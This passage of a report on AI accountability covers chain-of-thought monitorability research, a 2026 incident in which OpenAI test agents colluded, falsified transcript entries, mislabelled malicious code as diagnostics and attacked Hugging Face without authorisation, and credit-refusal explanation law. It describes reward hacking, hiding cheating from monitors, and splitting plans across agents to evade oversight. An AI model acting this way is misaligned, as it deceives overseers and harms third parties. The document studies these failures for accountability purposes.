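| Dwells on the 30-day limit | Refuse | 90% | 50% | 0.85 |
| Dwells on the 30-day limit | Pay | 10% | 50% | −2.32 |
| Equally vague in all four attempts | Refuse | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The decision fits the reasoning 90% of the time, so informative reasoning scores 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or about 0.53 bits on average, which is the mutual information between the reasoning and the decision. A reader who starts with one bit of uncertainty about the decision has 0.47 bits left after reading the reasoning.

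A model could also earn this reward with a private code, such as beginning its reasoning with "Good morning" whenever it is about to refuse. To discourage this, the training penalises the model if the same reasoning leads to different outputs than it did in the original model. It also gives every attempt in the most informative quarter the same reward, so that training concentrates on the vaguer ones.

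The first of the three test models, gpt-oss-120b, had been trained to keep its reasoning short. Its score for complete and readable reasoning on science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The extra training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the savings in length, but on competition maths it recovered only 24% of the loss.

In the second case, Qwen2.5-7B had learned to write code that passed the visible tests without solving the problem, and to hide this from a monitor. In the third, gpt-oss-120b worked in customer support and denied product defects. Its developers had trained it on invented documents about concealing defects and about a monitor that would get it shut down for reasoning openly about hiding them.

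| | Coding model, before | Coding model, after | Support model, before | Support model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats or denies a defect | 86.3% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Share of those cases the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| Misbehaves without the monitor noticing | about 85% | about 17% | about 34% | about 2% |

Both models misbehaved less, although nobody had rewarded good behaviour. The training mostly made the coding model write reasoning that already led to correct code. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating. Longer reasoning explains little of the gain, since a coding model rewarded only for length wrote about as much, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheating.

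The benefit is less certain for a model whose reasoning is already good. In gpt-oss-120b, 41.9% of chains of thought contained at least one passage that clearly affected the answer. That share rose to at most 45.5%, an increase well within the margin of error.

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues prove that a monitor can benefit from reasoning only if the reasoning carries information about the output. They also show that this is not enough, because the information may be about something other than what the monitor is looking for. Their proof assumes that the monitored property depends only on the output and perhaps the prompt. That assumption holds for whether an agent refused, but not for whether a staff note caused the refusal, because two agents can read the same file and write the same refusal for different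 reasons.

### Closing the route around the reasoning

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) addresses the problem of the staff note more directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning can strengthen influences on the answer that bypass the written reasoning as well as those that pass through it. Jia, Benton and Easley tested four ways of weakening the direct route from prompt to answer without changing the rewards. In the most consistent one, only the reasoning part of each attempt contributes directly to updates to the model's weights. The approach doesn't require anyone to guess in advance which influence the model might hide.

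They used three tasks:

| Task | Model | Result compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with a professor's guess that is right 75% of the time | Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | All four methods made the reasoning contain the guess more often |
| Repairing faulty code | Gemma 3, 4 and 12 billion | With three methods, the reasoning much more often showed that the model was just listing the expected test answers |
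| General maths, with wrong hints added only in testing | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Open acknowledgement of the hint stayed stable, while under ordinary training it declined |

The arithmetic measure can give too high a score, because a correct calculation contains the guess whenever the guess is right. Jia and colleagues therefore changed the number either in the prompt or in the reasoning and checked which change moved the answer more. The prompt mattered more after ordinary training, but with three of the methods the reasoning mattered about as much or more.

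The training made shortcuts easier to see but mostly didn't stop them. The code models still passed nearly all the visible tests and, at the 4-billion-parameter size, only about a third of the hidden ones. The maths model followed wrong hints about as often as before. Being able to see the shortcuts could still help an auditor, since a company that knows what influenced its agent can forbid it.

### From small models to frontier models

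Jia and colleagues found the same pattern at 4 and 12 billion parameters, which is some evidence that it doesn't disappear with size, but they haven't tested frontier models or agents on long tasks. Bakker and Anwar's group used models of up to 120 billion parameters, but their reward takes a lot of compute on tasks with many steps, because the software has to score many alternative continuations. They also leave open whether the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion.

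Model size may matter most because the most capable models can do much more without written reasoning, as AISI found, and a refund decision probably needs none. Making such a model decide only through its written reasoning would mean training it not to use an ability it already has, and the experiments on small models can't show what would be lost.

Confessions avoid this difficulty, and OpenAI tested them on what was then a frontier model, though with little training. Their weak point is the judge, which can miss false statements. The reader who commented on Barak and colleagues' post expected the method to work while models are bad at predicting which false statements will go undetected. A more capable model may notice more of its own mistakes, but it may also be better at predicting what the judge will miss.

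## Agents' recorded reasoning in the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and began working together to cheat on the test. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had asked for. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. On July 20, a week after the break-in ended, OpenAI linked it to its agents, and it disclosed the break-in the next day.

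The agents had written out their reasoning throughout, and OpenAI had kept it. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. They published their findings on August 26 in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the same day.

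### What the actions left open

METR used a model to scan samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for signs of what the agents believed, and found no case where an agent concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was intended. Many agents wrote that it was not. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part, so it should continue. With only a log of the agents' actions, a charitable reader could have supposed that they took Hugging Face for part of their hacking test.

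The reasoning also explains behaviour that would otherwise look senseless. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. They could have submitted these answers and got full marks, but they spent days on further cheating projects. They had read a paper about the test and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had got an answer improperly. OpenAI was running no such check. An investigator with only a log of the agents' actions would have had to guess why they carried on.

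To find out why agents joined the attack, METR had a model label the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
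| Following another agent's assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Getting the program they had to attack reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents had an average of 3.7 reasons each, so a log with a single field for the main reason would have lost most of them. The model labeled the single main motive as understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% of agents, and as finding solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30%. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better wouldn't stop agents that already have them and want to fool the examiner. But METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully, and it found the two motives hard to tell apart in many cases.

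### Checking the reasons against behaviour

These are only the agents' stated reasons. The best way to test them would be to run the agents again with one thing changed, for example by telling them nobody would read their transcripts, and see whether they still attacked Hugging Face. METR couldn't do this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

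Other evidence supports at least one of the reasons. Many agents wrote that their tasks were impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up than one that some model had solved:

`(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47 times as likely`

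This doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the cheating, but it's what one would expect if the agents' explanation was true.

The reasons were also unflattering. An agent trying to look good would be unlikely to write that it was exceeding its authority. But even a candid agent may not have listed every cause. OpenAI searched the reasoning from past training runs and found that training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating and for probing systems they weren't supposed to touch. In one run that contributed to the main model, this probing became more common as training went on. OpenAI also believes that the unauthorised messaging developed from training that rewarded agents for cooperating through an official tool.

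An agent might honestly write that it is joining because its peers are, without being able to tell that training made this reason persuasive. OpenAI could look for that influence only because it had kept reasoning from earlier training runs. A company can use such an archive even if many of the reasons are incomplete, because it is looking for changes in what models write over time.

The agents' actions were sometimes better evidence of deception aimed at people than their recorded reasoning was. METR found in its scans that agents very rarely reasoned about hiding from humans, and then only weakly. Yet one agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as temporary diagnostics, which was false regardless of what the agent had written in its chain of thought.

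### Altering the record of actions

At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and looser criteria gave estimates of around 50%. In all the cases METR saw, the agents wanted to trick the automated scorer rather than people. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The ones METR found were small, obvious tests, but METR couldn't rule out subtler ones. A hash chain wouldn't have exposed any of these entries.

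OpenAI's and METR's accounts of the tampering are hard to reconcile. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, but METR found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both statements could be true if graders and monitors use a different copy from the one METR received. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own, so it couldn't comment on the discrepancy.

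The agents showed little interest in altering their reasoning, although a scorer that read the full transcript would have found plenty of admissions there. One agent asked itself whether its thoughts were logged and seems to have decided that they were. METR isn't sure why the agents drew this distinction, but suggests several explanations:

- OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, and the agents may have had this policy in mind.
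- They may have learned during training that they didn't need to worry about scorers reading their reasoning.
- They may have concluded from the paper about the test, or from general knowledge, that scorers of this kind look only at actions.

If training is the explanation, it is encouraging for developers who keep reasoning away from graders. The agents tried hard to pass, and they tampered mainly with the part of the record they expected the scorer to judge. But the same explanation would also be a warning about permanent records, because agents that expect someone to judge their reasoning might tamper with it too.

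The evidence for this is only suggestive. A controlled comparison would give the same test to two versions of a model, only one of which had its reasoning graded in training, with both believing that a scorer would read their transcripts. METR had no second version to compare. It's also uncertain whether the main model's reasoning went ungraded in training, since OpenAI withheld details of that training and had accidentally graded the reasoning of several other models.

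The agents may also have been unable to change their reasoning much, since GPT-5.6 Sol had little control over its reasoning in OpenAI's tests. METR looked for signs of interest partly in the agents' reasoning, so an agent that was good at leaving things out of it could have seemed uninterested.

Agents that imagined a scorer would review the record put a great deal of work into making it look better. People who favour permanent records hope that the prospect of review will improve conduct, but for agents with impossible tasks, behaving properly would have meant accepting failure. This was an extreme case, but a shop that sets its refund agent targets the agent can't meet honestly would create the same incentive on a smaller scale.

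### Missing data and unreliable readers

METR believes it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board between July 7 and 13. Most transcripts were missing a small part, and some agents also communicated elsewhere. Many agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. METR doesn't know why they stopped or how they would have submitted their answers.

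The largest gaps came from the scope of the investigation. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the unauthorised message boards that OpenAI's agents had used since May, the agents' continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13, and the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

Even the material METR had was too much for three people to read, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

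The analysing agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. When one wrote up the code change labelled as diagnostics, it failed to make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. METR asked a second agent to review the case, and it answered that the first may have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR noticed no outright lies but couldn't rule them out, particularly because the same model had taken part in the attack.

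This is a problem for any large archive of reasons. A shop manager can read a few hundred refund decisions, but a company with millions will probably use a model to review them. That model then does most of the judging, and it may be too lenient toward reasoning like its own. Using another developer's model might reduce this bias, but that model would need access to the transcripts.

The raw reasoning was also hard to follow because it was full of abbreviations and references to earlier work. METR marked places in its paraphrases where it wasn't sure what the agent had meant. The agents wrote frankly, unlike the smooth reasons hiding the truth that people usually worry will fill permanent records. But outsiders could barely read the notes, so investigators learned most of what they did through another model's interpretation.

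### Who holds the record

METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased others. The public can read verbatim reasoning from at most thirty of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 2%. Paraphrases are a poor substitute for judging whether an agent knew it was doing something wrong, because the answer can depend on a word or two. OpenAI's own report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models or from OpenAI's employees, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*.

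OpenAI could also remove any other non-public information from METR's report. METR states that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. But METR also says that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its findings and took no payment apart from the computing credits.

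In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". On the forum LessWrong, one reader discussing the *Brief independent investigation* argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and decide whether to invite the same people back. This reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, required by law if companies wouldn't agree to it. Another reader objected that investigators had no access to the main model and had to rely on a model involved in the attack for their analysis.

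Others pointed out in OpenAI's defence that it had invited the investigators back twice when their data proved inadequate. This mattered because the roughly 285 transcripts they had on the first two visits were of little use for estimating how many agents stayed out of the attack, since OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI added a much larger set, found with a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

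Still, as in Redwood's review of the accidental grading, OpenAI controlled the evidence and the investigators couldn't impose consequences. Here OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. The law doesn't yet do much to change this. According to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026), US state AI laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. A developer could apparently comply with the reporting rules without keeping any record of an agent's reasoning.

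### Reasoning that no monitor was checking

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring chains of thought, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because even a mediocre monitor should flag reasoning like "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", which one agent wrote on finding the board. OpenAI had previously concentrated this kind of monitoring on employees' use of its coding agents rather than on research tests. The alert that eventually led it to the agents, on July 19, came from a cybersecurity tool that had detected unusual activity.

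OpenAI built its current monitoring system after it knew what had happened, so the system's success on this incident is weak evidence of how well it would detect a different one. METR has since reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

Someone also has to act on an alert. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an earlier run of the same hacking test, in which agents were again using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of an internal system. It fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests within days. OpenAI says the leaders responsible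 for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the message board at the time.

OpenAI has changed its alert procedure as well as the monitor. Staff who receive a severe alert now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they cannot. This change is probably as important as the monitoring itself, because it makes pausing the default when staff are unsure.

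The new monitors also cover reinforcement learning, which brings the reasoning closer to the systems that train the model. OpenAI plans to use more reward models to discourage unsafe behaviour in training, and it will have to hide the reasoning from them.

In this case, a single transcript usually contained clear signs of cheating and coordination. A LessWrong commenter warned that future agents might divide the work so that each one's reasoning looks harmless, and the company would have to reconstruct the plan from hundreds of transcripts. Bovens's problem of many hands would then apply to the agents as well as to the people who deploy them.

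### Does accountability need readable reasoning?

In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, the legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. They conclude that developers must not make AI more capable if doing so makes it harder for people to scrutinise. They open with the Hugging Face incident, which they call a conspiracy, and write that this was the summer AI "turned guilty".

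Words like these imply something about what the agents knew and intended. The messages alone show that the agents coordinated, and reveal a good deal about their cheating. But the clearest evidence that they knew they lacked permission is in their chains of thought, as is the evidence that a few had scruples, including one that recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. If the agents had been able to plan this without writing it down, investigators could have reconstructed most of what happened but would have understood much less about why. On this point, the case supports O'Keefe and Winter.

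The investigation gives less support for keeping agents' stated reasons as accountability records when the question is who should answer for the attack. OpenAI and Hugging Face traced it to OpenAI's agents without needing the agents' reasoning, by matching stolen credentials, an account and a server name that appeared in both companies' investigations. Proof that an agent knew it was trespassing also doesn't show that any person intended the trespass. Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in.

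OpenAI's responsibility depends more on what its staff knew in May and June and why they let the tests continue, which the agents' chains of thought can't show. A record of human decisions, like the one Ojewale and colleagues propose, would be more useful because it could include why the staff on call saw no need to stop the test on June 27.

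## Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

OpenAI could decide how much of its agents' reasoning to show the public, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) entitles anyone refused a loan by a US lender to specific reasons. Congress added this requirement in 1976, so lenders have had fifty years of practice at recording reasons. Many of them let a scoring formula make the decision, so, like companies using AI agents, they have to put a software decision into words.

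If the shop from the earlier examples offered a store card and let software decide who gets one, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) would require the shop to give every rejected applicant an explanation. The Act doesn't cover refunds.

### What lenders owe applicants

Regulation B sets out the details. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, writes and interprets it. The duty applies to any "adverse action", which includes refusing an application, closing an account, worsening its terms and declining to raise a credit limit.

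Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A refusal must come in writing. It must either give the reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them, after which the lender has another 30 days to answer. The duty is lighter for some businesses and small lenders:

| Situation | What the lender must do |
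|---|---|
| A consumer applies | Send a written notice with the reasons, or with the right to ask for them |
| A business with revenue of up to $1 million applies | Much the same, but the lender may announce the refusal orally |
| A larger business applies | Give written reasons only if the business asks in writing within 60 days |
| The lender received no more than 150 applications last year | Give the notice and the reasons orally, if it prefers |

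A lender's reasons for refusing credit must be specific and include the principal ones. The lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or missed the required score. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

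These records are not permanent. The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires lenders to keep the application, the information they used to evaluate it, the notice and the reasons for 25 months, or usually 12 months for business credit. Lenders who learn that they are under investigation or being sued must keep them longer. If a computer makes the decision, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12* lets the lender keep only the information that someone entered into the computer. Neither text mentions the scoring model, so a lender could apparently comply and still be unable to rerun an old decision.

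### A duty to be accurate

The commentary also states that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This is close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. If the lender based the decision on a scoring system, it may name only factors the system scored and may not leave out any that was a principal reason.

A lender must disclose an actual reason for refusing credit even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The CFPB gives the example of "age of automobile".

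### Two lawful reasons for one refusal

Lenders that must give accurate reasons still have a lot of freedom in choosing which reasons to give. Suppose a shop scores applicants for its card on three factors and requires 57 points. One applicant gets 20 points for income, 15 for credit history and 10 for how she uses her existing cards, for a total of 45. All three factors contributed to her total, so the shop needs a way to decide which were the principal reasons for refusing her.

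The commentary describes two acceptable methods. The shop can compare her points with the averages for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the averages for all applicants. Either way, it names the factors on which she falls furthest short:

`shortfall = average points for the factor − the applicant's points`

| Factor | Her points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
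|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 28 | 8 | 25 | 5 |
| Credit history | 15 | 18 | 3 | 30 | 15 |
| Card use | 10 | 12 | 2 | 14 | 4 |

The refused applicant's main problem is her income when she is compared with people who barely passed, but her credit history when she is compared with all applicants. Applicants near the pass mark tend to have weak histories too, so hers hardly stands out among them. The shop could lawfully send her a notice giving either reason, although the formula and her points are the same in both cases.

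Rerunning the decision doesn't settle which reason is the real one. With the average applicant's credit history, she would score 60 and get the card, but with the average applicant's income she would score only 50. If she instead had the credit history of someone near the pass mark, she would score 48, and with that person's income she would score 53, neither of which is enough. The shop can test a staff note by deleting it, but every applicant has some income, so testing hers means choosing a replacement figure, and the result depends on that choice.

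The difference matters to the applicant. She might wait for a pay rise if the notice gives her income as the reason, but order her credit report and find a mistake in it if the reason is her credit history. The shop could avoid the problem here by listing all three factors, but it would have to choose among them if its formula had a dozen. Regulation B doesn't require the lender to tell her which comparison it used, so a lender could choose the one whose reasons draw fewer complaints without writing anything false.

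### Reasons from machine-learning models

Subtraction works on this scorecard because each factor has its own points. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of factors, and each factor's effect can depend on the others. Lenders with such models can use attribution methods, which divide the difference between the applicant's score and a comparison score among the factors.

A popular method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. The software starts with the details of a comparison applicant and swaps in the real applicant's details one factor at a time, noting how far the score falls with each swap. It repeats this for every possible order of swaps and averages the results:

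`Shapley value = average over all orders of (score before the swap − score after it)`

In a hypothetical case, the comparison applicant scores 73. The model subtracts 8 points for a low income and 20 points for a short credit history, heavy card use, or both. An applicant with all three problems scores 45. Her income lowers her score by 8 points whatever order the software swaps in her details. Her credit history lowers it by 20 points if the software swaps it in before her card use and by nothing if it comes afterwards, so its average effect is 10 points. The same is true of her card use. The three values add up to the whole gap of 28 points.

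A lender could also ask how many points she would gain by fixing one problem and leaving the others as they are:

| Factor | Shapley value | Points gained by fixing only this |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 10 | 0 |
| Card use | 10 | 0 |
| Income | 8 | 8 |

Shapley values put income last, while the one-change test puts it first. Both columns are calculated correctly, but they differ because either of the other two problems is enough on its own to trigger the 20-point penalty. The same kind of overlap could mislead an auditor who reruns a refund decision without the staff note. If the file also contained an old complaint that was enough on its own to make the agent refuse, the agent would still refuse, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the note didn't matter.

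Shapley values also depend on the comparison applicant. For the simple scorecard, they equal the shortfalls in the earlier table, so the lender still has to choose whether to compare the applicant with people near the pass mark or with all applicants. They are also hard to compute. Twenty factors have more than two quintillion possible orders, so software usually samples some of them or takes shortcuts. Some swaps create impossible people, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit history, and a model's score for such a person may mean very little.

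These disagreements also occur outside invented examples. Krishna and colleagues reported in 2022 that popular attribution methods often disagree about which factors mattered most to a model's prediction.

The commentary allows any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either comparison. This standard is loose because the two comparisons can yield different factors, and it is hard to apply to a model that doesn't assign points to each factor separately.

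### The withdrawn guidance on AI

The CFPB addressed these models in two circulars, which are statements advising the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lender can't defend itself by saying that it doesn't understand its own model. A footnote adds that explanations lenders generate after the decision only approximate the model, so the lender must be able to check that they are accurate, which may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret.

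*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders against ticking whichever reason came closest on Regulation B's sample form. The form lists 23 reasons and has one open field, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). If a model turned someone down because of her profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably be unlawful, even if the lender believed that the profession mattered because of future earnings. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where he shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop.

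Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawals are "not necessarily final" because the CFPB was still reviewing its guidance.

The legal duty hasn't changed, however. The circulars imposed no requirements of their own, and the accuracy rule remains in the official commentary. Lenders and applicants have lost the CFPB's explicit statement that opacity is no excuse, along with its worked examples. A lender with an opaque model might now argue otherwise in court, but the rule has no exception for complicated models, and the lender would have to explain why it should.

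### What an applicant can do with a reason

In April 2026 the CFPB issued the rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, which made three changes to the regulation from July 21. It removed liability for disparate impact, meaning policies that look neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group without adequate justification. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted special credit programmes run by for-profit lenders. The National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the rule, confirms in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the sections on notices and record-keeping did not change.

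Even so, the rule makes some notices less useful. A lender's model might mark down applicants in a profession made up mostly of women. The lender would still have to tell a rejected applicant that her profession was the reason. Before July, she could have used Regulation B to argue that the factor excluded women without a good business reason. Now she would have to show that the lender intended to disadvantage women. The notice can't show this, because it gives the factor but not the lender's reason for using it. In Bovens's terms, the lender still has to explain itself, but it is less likely to face consequences.

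She may have other options. NCLC points out that disparate-impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act for home loans and under some state laws, and that courts may reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA. Two lawsuits also seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed one in Washington, D.C. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed the other on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from NCLC, which is helping to represent them.

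### Do the notices work?

Congress hoped that lenders would discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, and that applicants would learn how to improve their credit or correct mistakes. The circulars mostly cite a 1976 Senate report and court opinions as evidence. These explain the purpose of the notices, but don't measure how many applicants benefited or how many lenders changed their behaviour.

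The strongest case for notices is that they help people find mistakes. In a 2013 study, the Federal Trade Commission found that about one in five consumers had disputed an error on at least one of their three credit reports and had a credit bureau correct it. A stated reason can help such people even if it describes the decision imperfectly. If the store card applicant's credit history was weak because of a stranger's unpaid debt, a notice that mentioned her history anywhere would give her a reason to check it. Correcting the error might raise her score for credit history to the average of 30 points and get her the card.

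This defence of imperfect reasons works only if the notice lists the factor that contains the mistake. A notice that listed only her income would be lawful but wouldn't help her find the debt. It's also hard to tell how much the reasons help applicants, because a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, already requires lenders to tell them when information from a credit report contributed to a refusal.

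Colorado will try a more direct approach from January 1, 2027, when banks there must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account and give them a way to correct it, as Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. Under such a rule, the applicant could find the stranger's debt no matter which factor the bank considered most important. But a model may use hundreds of pieces of data, and she would have to work out which to check.

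Notices are less suited to exposing discrimination. A lender might tell a Black applicant that her income is too low while approving white applicants who earn the same. Her notice would look ordinary, and she wouldn't see other applicants' files. Finding the discrimination requires comparing many applicants, just as finding the influence of staff notes requires comparing many refund requests. Rouzer cites evidence that lenders refused mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants regardless of credit score, income and loan size. This evidence comes from comparing outcomes, and finding it didn't require the stated reasons.

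Such comparisons depend on records about all applicants, including their race and sex. Regulation B requires lenders to collect these details for only some loans. In 2026, the CFPB issued a second rule that narrows its planned collection of data on small-business lending (KPMG, 2026). Supporters say this will make things simpler for lenders, but it will also leave less data for comparisons.

The duty to give reasons may still have the deterrent effect that Congress hoped for. A lender might drop an embarrassing factor from its formula to avoid naming it in thousands of letters. Measuring this effect would require comparing lenders' formulas with and without the duty, which is difficult because the duty has applied across the country for decades.

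### A language model's own account of a refusal

Suppose the shop replaces its scorecard with an agent that reads each application, decides, and writes a reason. The agent refuses someone and writes "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", a phrase lenders already use. The phrase is specific and could pass for a principal reason, but the shop also has to make sure it is accurate.

The commentary has separate rules for scoring systems and for judgement. When a person decides, the reasons must relate to factors in the applicant's record that the person actually reviewed. It's unclear how this applies to a language model, which processes every word in the file. If that counts as reviewing, the agent could meet this requirement by naming almost anything in the file. But the reasons must also be the principal ones, so the shop would break the rule if the agent cited income when it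 had refused credit mainly because of the applicant's neighbourhood.

Models often leave out what changed their answers, so the agent's own account is weak evidence on this point, and the shop would need to test it. It could rerun 100 applications that the agent said it refused because of income, with a higher income in each. If the agent still refused 70, its stated reason would be doubtful in many of those cases, although some applicants may have had a second problem serious enough on its own. The shop should also change details the agent never mentions, such as the applicant's name or neighbourhood, because only those changes would reveal an unstated reason.

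A lender that relied on an explanation produced after or alongside the decision, without checking that it was accurate, would be taking a legal risk. The CFPB warned about this in a footnote to its 2022 circular. The circular has since been withdrawn, but that did not make inaccurate notices lawful.

Adding a scorecard before the agent wouldn't remove the problem. Under the commentary, the reasons must come from whichever part of the process the applicant failed. If she passed the scorecard and the agent then refused her after reading her bank statements, the shop couldn't cite her scorecard points as the reasons. If the scorecard gave a borderline result and the agent made the final decision, the reasons would have to come from both.

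The safer design is to let the agent read documents and enter the figures, and leave the decision to the scorecard. The shop can then calculate the reasons from the points. The agent might still misread a payslip, but the applicant could discover that from a notice that gave her income as a reason. The shop would lose whatever the agent's judgement added, such as noticing that a low income was due to three months of parental leave. It could recover some of that by letting the agent flag unusual cases for an employee, who would have to give reasons for any refusal.

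## Explanation and logging duties in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people ask a company to explain an automated refusal. The company must explain how its software used the person's data, whereas US lenders must name the principal reasons for a refusal. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds a second right to an explanation and will require logs from AI systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit. It does not require companies to store everything a model does in logs that nobody can alter, although some companies that sell logging software imply that it does. The GDPR would often forbid keeping such logs permanently.

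### A refused phone contract

A mobile operator refused a customer, called CK in the court documents, a contract costing €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating firm, used an automated assessment to conclude that she couldn't afford it. Her dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, whose ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what a company must tell someone in her position.

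CK had first complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to explain the logic of its assessment. The firm went to court, arguing that the logic was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. The firm had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The Austrian court considered this too little to explain the score.

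The firm provided no further information after losing, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the firm had already done enough. CK sued again. The Vienna court in the second case found clear signs that the firm's information was false. The explanation was easy to follow but didn't match the real decision, because it showed CK to have very good credit, while the assessment that lost her the contract had rated her as not creditworthy.

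An expert told the Vienna court what CK would need:

- her personal data that went into the score
- the formula
- the value the firm had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

To let her check all this, the expert also wanted the firm to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the CJEU how much of this information the firm had to give her.

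### An accurate explanation that she can understand

The CJEU held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A company therefore can't sacrifice accuracy to make its explanation easier to understand, or the reverse.

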